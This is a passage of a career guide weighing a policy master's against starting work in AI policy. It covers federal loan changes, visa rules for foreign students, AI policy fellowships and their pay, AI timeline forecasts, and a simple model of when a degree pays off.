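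The rule is also in dispute. *Reimagining and Improving Student Education (RISE)*, from NAICU, an association of private universities, refers to a federal court stay by July 8 and to interim guidance from the Department on which degrees count as professional. The stay probably doesn't bring back Grad PLUS for new borrowers, because Congress ended the program by law, but it could affect which degrees qualify for the higher limit. Applicants should therefore ask the university's aid office before relying on either figure.

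Private loans can fill the gap, but they don't qualify for Public Service Loan Forgiveness, which cancels the rest of a federal loan after the borrower has made ten years of payments while working for a government or non-profit. The new limits therefore make grants more valuable to future public servants. Coefficient Giving's published criteria do not mention loans, so it is unclear whether an applicant who could borrow privately counts as having enough funding.

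### Students from outside the US

Foreign students usually study in the US on an F-1 visa. According to an 80,000 Hours guide, they can work only on campus for their first two semesters. After the degree they can work in the US for up to one year under Optional Practical Training, or three if the degree counts as STEM. The guide is a few years old and immigration rules change, so students should confirm all of this with the university's international office before they accept a place.

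These rules make Georgetown's evening classes less of an advantage for foreign students, who can't work in a congressional office or think tank during their first year. They can take campus research jobs, but Georgetown has a limited number and caps them at 20 hours a week.

For a foreign student who wants to stay in the US, a degree's STEM label can matter more than its content, because it brings two more years of permission to work. Some policy degrees qualify because they include a little data science, and 80,000 Hours gives Georgetown's MPP as an example. At current rates, its tuition is about $25,600 higher than the security studies degree's, but the extra two years could well be worth that.

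Most federal jobs require US citizenship, even for graduates who have permission to work, so noncitizens will mostly have to look to think tanks, research groups and companies. Noncitizens who plan to work for their own government have less reason to pay American prices. The guide's figures, from about 2023, are about $43,000 for Cambridge's one-year master's in technology policy and about $3,200 in total for ETH Zurich's two-year degree in science, technology and policy. 80,000 Hours generally prefers US degrees to these, but its advice is for people who want to work in US policy.

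## Is it better to study first or start work now?

80,000 Hours advises most undergraduates to work for one to three years before starting a policy master's, mainly because exploring careers is cheaper before a degree than after. A graduate who spends a year in a congressional office and hates it has lost a year, and would also have lost the tuition if they had done a master's first. 80,000 Hours thinks many people go straight to graduate school because it is the easiest next step, with little idea of what they want to work on. Employers also tend to ignore unrelated jobs held before a graduate degree, so a job that doesn't work out does less harm at that stage.

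Work experience also strengthens an application. The average policy master's student is about 26 and has worked for around three years. Experience can partly make up for weak grades, and stronger applicants tend to get more financial aid. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top policy schools accept 15% to 50% of applicants, so many people could get in without work experience. For them, the benefit of working first is more likely to be a bigger tuition discount, a better internship and a clearer idea of which classes to take.

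People who plan to work first can still apply to one or two favourite schools in their final year of college. They may be able to defer a place, and a rejection doesn't seem to hurt a later application. The danger is that they accept an offer just because they have one.

### Who should go straight to graduate school

The advice is mainly for people who have just left college. For someone who has already worked in another field for several years, a master's may be the quickest way into policy, or even the only one. 80,000 Hours also sees a stronger case for immediate study when a person is confident about policy and already has an offer from their first-choice school. Another exception is a good five-year course that combines a bachelor's with a master's. It saves a year, but it gives students less time to build contacts and may tie them to a weaker university.

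Probably the most important exception is people who can't get useful policy work without a degree. It is hard for people to know whether they are in this position without applying for jobs. A few rejections from well-known fellowships are weak evidence, because these programmes take few people. Applicants should also apply for ordinary junior jobs in congressional offices and think tanks before concluding that they need a master's.

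### Fellowships that don't require a graduate degree

Policy fellowships (paid, fixed-term posts, often with training) are the closest substitute for a degree. Three organisations run well-known ones in AI policy: the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people in Washington offices; the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank; and GovAI, a research group. The terms below come from Horizon's announcement, as reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), and from IAPS's page *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* and GovAI's pages *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* and *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*.

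| Fellowship | Length and start | Pay | Open without a graduate degree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, junior fellow | 6 months, summer 2027 | $78,000 base salary | Yes, but only in think tanks |
| Horizon, fellow | 12 months, summer 2027 | $130,000 base salary | Yes, typically with at least 3 years of relevant work |
| IAPS | 3 months, February 22, 2027 | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows | Yes |
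| GovAI, Washington | 3 months, January 18, 2027 | $21,000 | Yes, including undergraduates |
| GovAI, London research track | 3 months, January 18, 2027 | £12,000 | Yes, but see below |

Horizon's salaries are presumably yearly rates, so a junior fellow would earn about half the stated amount in six months. IAPS pays another $3,000 to fellows based in Washington or London.

Horizon reserves its placements in federal agencies and Congress for full fellows, who typically have either a PhD or at least three years of relevant full-time work. Someone who goes straight from college to a two-year master's normally has neither and would still apply as a junior fellow. Three years in a relevant job would help an application for a full fellowship more than the master's would.

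IAPS requires no experience in policy or technology. On Think Tanks' *Summer 2026 IAPS AI Policy Fellowship* mentions past fellows who were partway through an undergraduate degree. GovAI has no strict degree requirements in London or Washington, but it expects the most promising London candidates to have relevant graduate study, research experience or professional experience. Foreign applicants have fewer options in Washington, where GovAI and IAPS accept only people who already have the right to work in the US. GovAI sponsors visas for London, and IAPS lets fellows work remotely from many countries.

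GovAI has a second London programme for people who don't want to do research. Its summer 2026 projects included some from the UK's AI Security Institute, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. The US government's Tech Force also offers software and AI specialists posts lasting one to two years (Euronews, 2025).

Someone on a three-month fellowship soon has to look for work again. More than half of the last IAPS cohort extended their stay by 4 to 12 weeks, which could mean their projects were going well or they had not yet found jobs. Horizon reports that over 90% of its former fellows moved into full-time policy or government roles. That is a good record, though careful selection probably explains part of it, as with the grant recipients.

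Fellowships can also be slow to start. Horizon's applications closed on August 30, 2026, for posts that begin the following summer. The other fellowships in the table have closed to applications too, while most policy master's programs accept applications for autumn entry between December and February. Someone deciding in December 2026 can apply for a degree right away but will have to wait for the next round of fellowships, so starting work now means finding a job outside these fellowships.

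80,000 Hours regards fellowships and internships more as complements to a master's than as replacements for one. Some people do both a fellowship and a graduate degree. Sumaya Nur Adan, for example, wrote about the international network of AI safety institutes during an IAPS fellowship, then co-founded an organisation and began a doctorate in computer science at Oxford.

### What a degree adds to experience

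In December 2023 Open Philanthropy published *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023), which describes twelve kinds of people it hoped would apply to its career development and transition programme for AI governance work. The list draws partly on conversations with experts about which skills the field lacked.

Eleven of the twelve profiles describe people who already have a profession or specialism. They include a hardware engineer from a company such as Nvidia, an information security specialist who has protected a large technology company's data, a lawyer with experience in liability or antitrust, and a policy professional who has spent years in Washington. One of the eleven requires no particular field, only strong people skills and at least ten years of professional experience. The remaining profile describes a person with strong research and writing skills who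 would suit a career in journalism.

None of the twelve is a recent graduate whose main qualification is a policy master's, though Hazell wrote that the list left out many promising people, so such applicants may still have had a chance. Several of the profiles, such as the economist and the legal scholar, would normally need an advanced degree, but in each case the value comes from knowing a subject well. A policy master's would give a chip engineer a rare combination of skills, while a politics graduate with the same degree would be competing with hundreds of similar people. The politics graduate may do better to spend that time becoming an expert in something, such as export controls or model testing, in a job or through a thesis.

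The list is three years old, but some employers still want the same kind of person. In July 2026 Horizon advertised a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship to place specialists in federal offices as soon as possible. Policymakers had identified a shortage of government staff who understood AI and cybersecurity, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026). The fellowship paid $170,000 to $200,000 or more to people who typically had at least two to six years of relevant experience. Its core qualifications included US citizenship and strong writing, but not a degree.

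### Short AI timelines

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. The shorter they are, the more a person gives up by spending the next few years in class. In its master's guide from about 2023, 80,000 Hours accepted that this counts against any graduate degree, and most of all against a six-year PhD on a subject that does little to solve the problem. But it thought urgency would rarely be a decisive reason for someone who otherwise wanted to work in AI policy to skip a policy master's.

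Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

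A student who applies for a two-year master's this winter will start in autumn 2027 and graduate in 2029. If these forecasts are right, AI will be better than top experts at writing memos and analysing policy before that student finishes, and perhaps before the first class. Governments may also have made some of their most important decisions about AI by then.

80,000 Hours has changed its position since it wrote the guide. In 2025 it shifted its focus to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, because it thought companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030. For people who already have some experience, such as those over 25, its *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* typically recommends spending 20 to 200 hours (at most five weeks of full-time work) reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then applying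 for jobs. This advice is in tension with the older view that urgency is rarely decisive, though it is not aimed at new graduates.

Some students are leaving university for work. Fortune (2025) reported that one student with no professional experience had dropped out to take a "high six-figure" job at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Policy students will rarely get such an offer, so choosing between study and work is harder for them.

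### Reasons to study anyway

It can be possible to keep working while studying, especially in Washington. Some AI policy programmes also fit around a course. Horizon's Career Accelerator runs remotely from September to May and is partly for graduate students who want to do policy projects alongside their research, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* pays $5,000 for five months of part-time work on putting a policy idea into practice.

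A PhD can also amount to a research job. A doctoral student who spends four years studying how to verify an international AI agreement may do as much useful work as a junior think tank researcher. But the early coursework in a US doctorate delays the research, and supervisors don't always allow a thesis on the most urgent question.

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024 for people in AI safety research, recommends that even those who would prefer a job apply, because the job market is very competitive and a PhD is a good place to work out a plan. It also points out that the academic calendar is rigid, so someone who applies in the autumn waits almost a year to begin. Leaving a course, by contrast, can take only days. This difference is a reason to apply early, though not necessarily to accept a place.

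Another reply is that the forecasts may be wrong. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. Then METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was making progress about twice as fast as before. The forecasters calculated that AI had sped progress up by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that speedup by November at less than 4%.

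The forecasters were very surprised within three months and could be surprised again, and METR's range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times. But all three revisions in 2026 shortened the timelines, so uncertainty is not a good reason to keep planning as if it were 2023.

Government may also matter more once AI is stronger. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and both would need officials to negotiate and enforce the rules. Their dates assume no substantial slowdown, so successful policy work would give people more time. But a crisis in 2028 would mostly give influence to people already in senior posts, and a recent graduate would be junior whether they had spent the previous two years studying or working.

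This last point can also favour study. A 22-year-old with no experience probably won't have much influence on AI policy by the end of 2027 by any route, so they give up less by planning for slower AI progress. A senior official who left government now to take a degree would give up far more.

### An illustration with numbers

A simple model shows how much the length of the timeline matters. Suppose a person's policy work will be useful for another *T* years, and each year of full-time work without the degree is worth 1. Starting work now is then worth *T*.

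Now suppose the person first takes a degree that lasts *D* years. During it they do a share *w* of a full-time job, which is worth *wD*. The degree then multiplies the value of each remaining year by *m*, which adds *m*(*T* − *D*). Studying is the better choice if *wD* + *m*(*T* − *D*) is greater than *T*, which means that:

*m* > (*T* − *wD*) / (*T* − *D*)

The table gives the value that *m* has to exceed. These numbers are illustrations and not estimates of what real degrees do.

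| Degree | *T* = 3 years | *T* = 5 years | *T* = 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year master's, no work | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| Two-year master's, no work | 3 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| Two-year master's, half-time work | 2 | 1.33 | 1.125 |
| Five-year PhD, no useful work before the end | Cannot pay | Cannot pay | 2 |
| Five-year PhD, half of it useful work | Cannot pay | Cannot pay | 1.5 |

With ten years left, a two-year master's has to make a person 25% more effective to make up for the lost work time, or 12.5% if they work half-time during it. That seems achievable for someone who needs the degree for a better job. With three years left, it has to make them three times as effective, or twice as effective with half-time work. Few degrees do that for people who could already get a policy job. A student who keeps working full-time loses no work time in this model, so any improvement is enough.

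*m* is a comparison between the graduate and the same person after two years of work, rather than that person today. Someone who spends those years in a congressional office also gains skills and contacts, so the degree has to be more useful than that experience.

### What the model leaves out

Application delays make a degree harder to justify on short timelines. Suppose someone has three years from December 2026 and can't start a master's until September 2027. What they do before then is the same either way, so the comparison starts when the course begins, with 2.25 years left. A two-year degree without work would leave three months afterward, and the person would have to be nine times as effective to make up for the time spent studying. With a ten-year horizon, the same delay raises the threshold only from 1.25 to about 1.28.

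Nobody knows *T*, and averaging the thresholds in the table gives the wrong answer. Someone who thinks three years and ten years are equally likely would have an average of 6.5 useful years if they started work now. A two-year master's without work would leave them either one year or eight, an average of 4.5. The threshold is therefore 6.5 divided by 4.5, or about 1.44, which is much closer to the ten-year figure than to the three-year one. For a five-year PhD, it is 2.6. Even a fairly small chance of long timelines can greatly strengthen the case for a master's, because most of the years in which a person could use the degree are in those futures.

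That calculation weights every year equally. If the years just before AI overtakes human experts matter more, the case for starting work is stronger. In the same example, if each year of the three-year future were worth three times as much, the threshold for the master's would rise to about 1.73.

Openings in policy can also be brief. Ogar's notice about the Rapid Response Fellowship appeared on July 3, 2026, and applications closed on July 22. Applicants needed to have the right experience already, so a student who planned to have it by 2029 could not apply. A similar opening in 2029 might favour the student, but the model cannot predict which year will matter.

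The model's largest omission is that some people can't get full-time policy work now because they lack a degree. If someone would otherwise spend the next two years in an unrelated job, a two-year master's takes no time away from policy work, and it is worthwhile if it makes them even slightly more effective afterwards. With a three-year timeline, though, they would have only one year left to use it.
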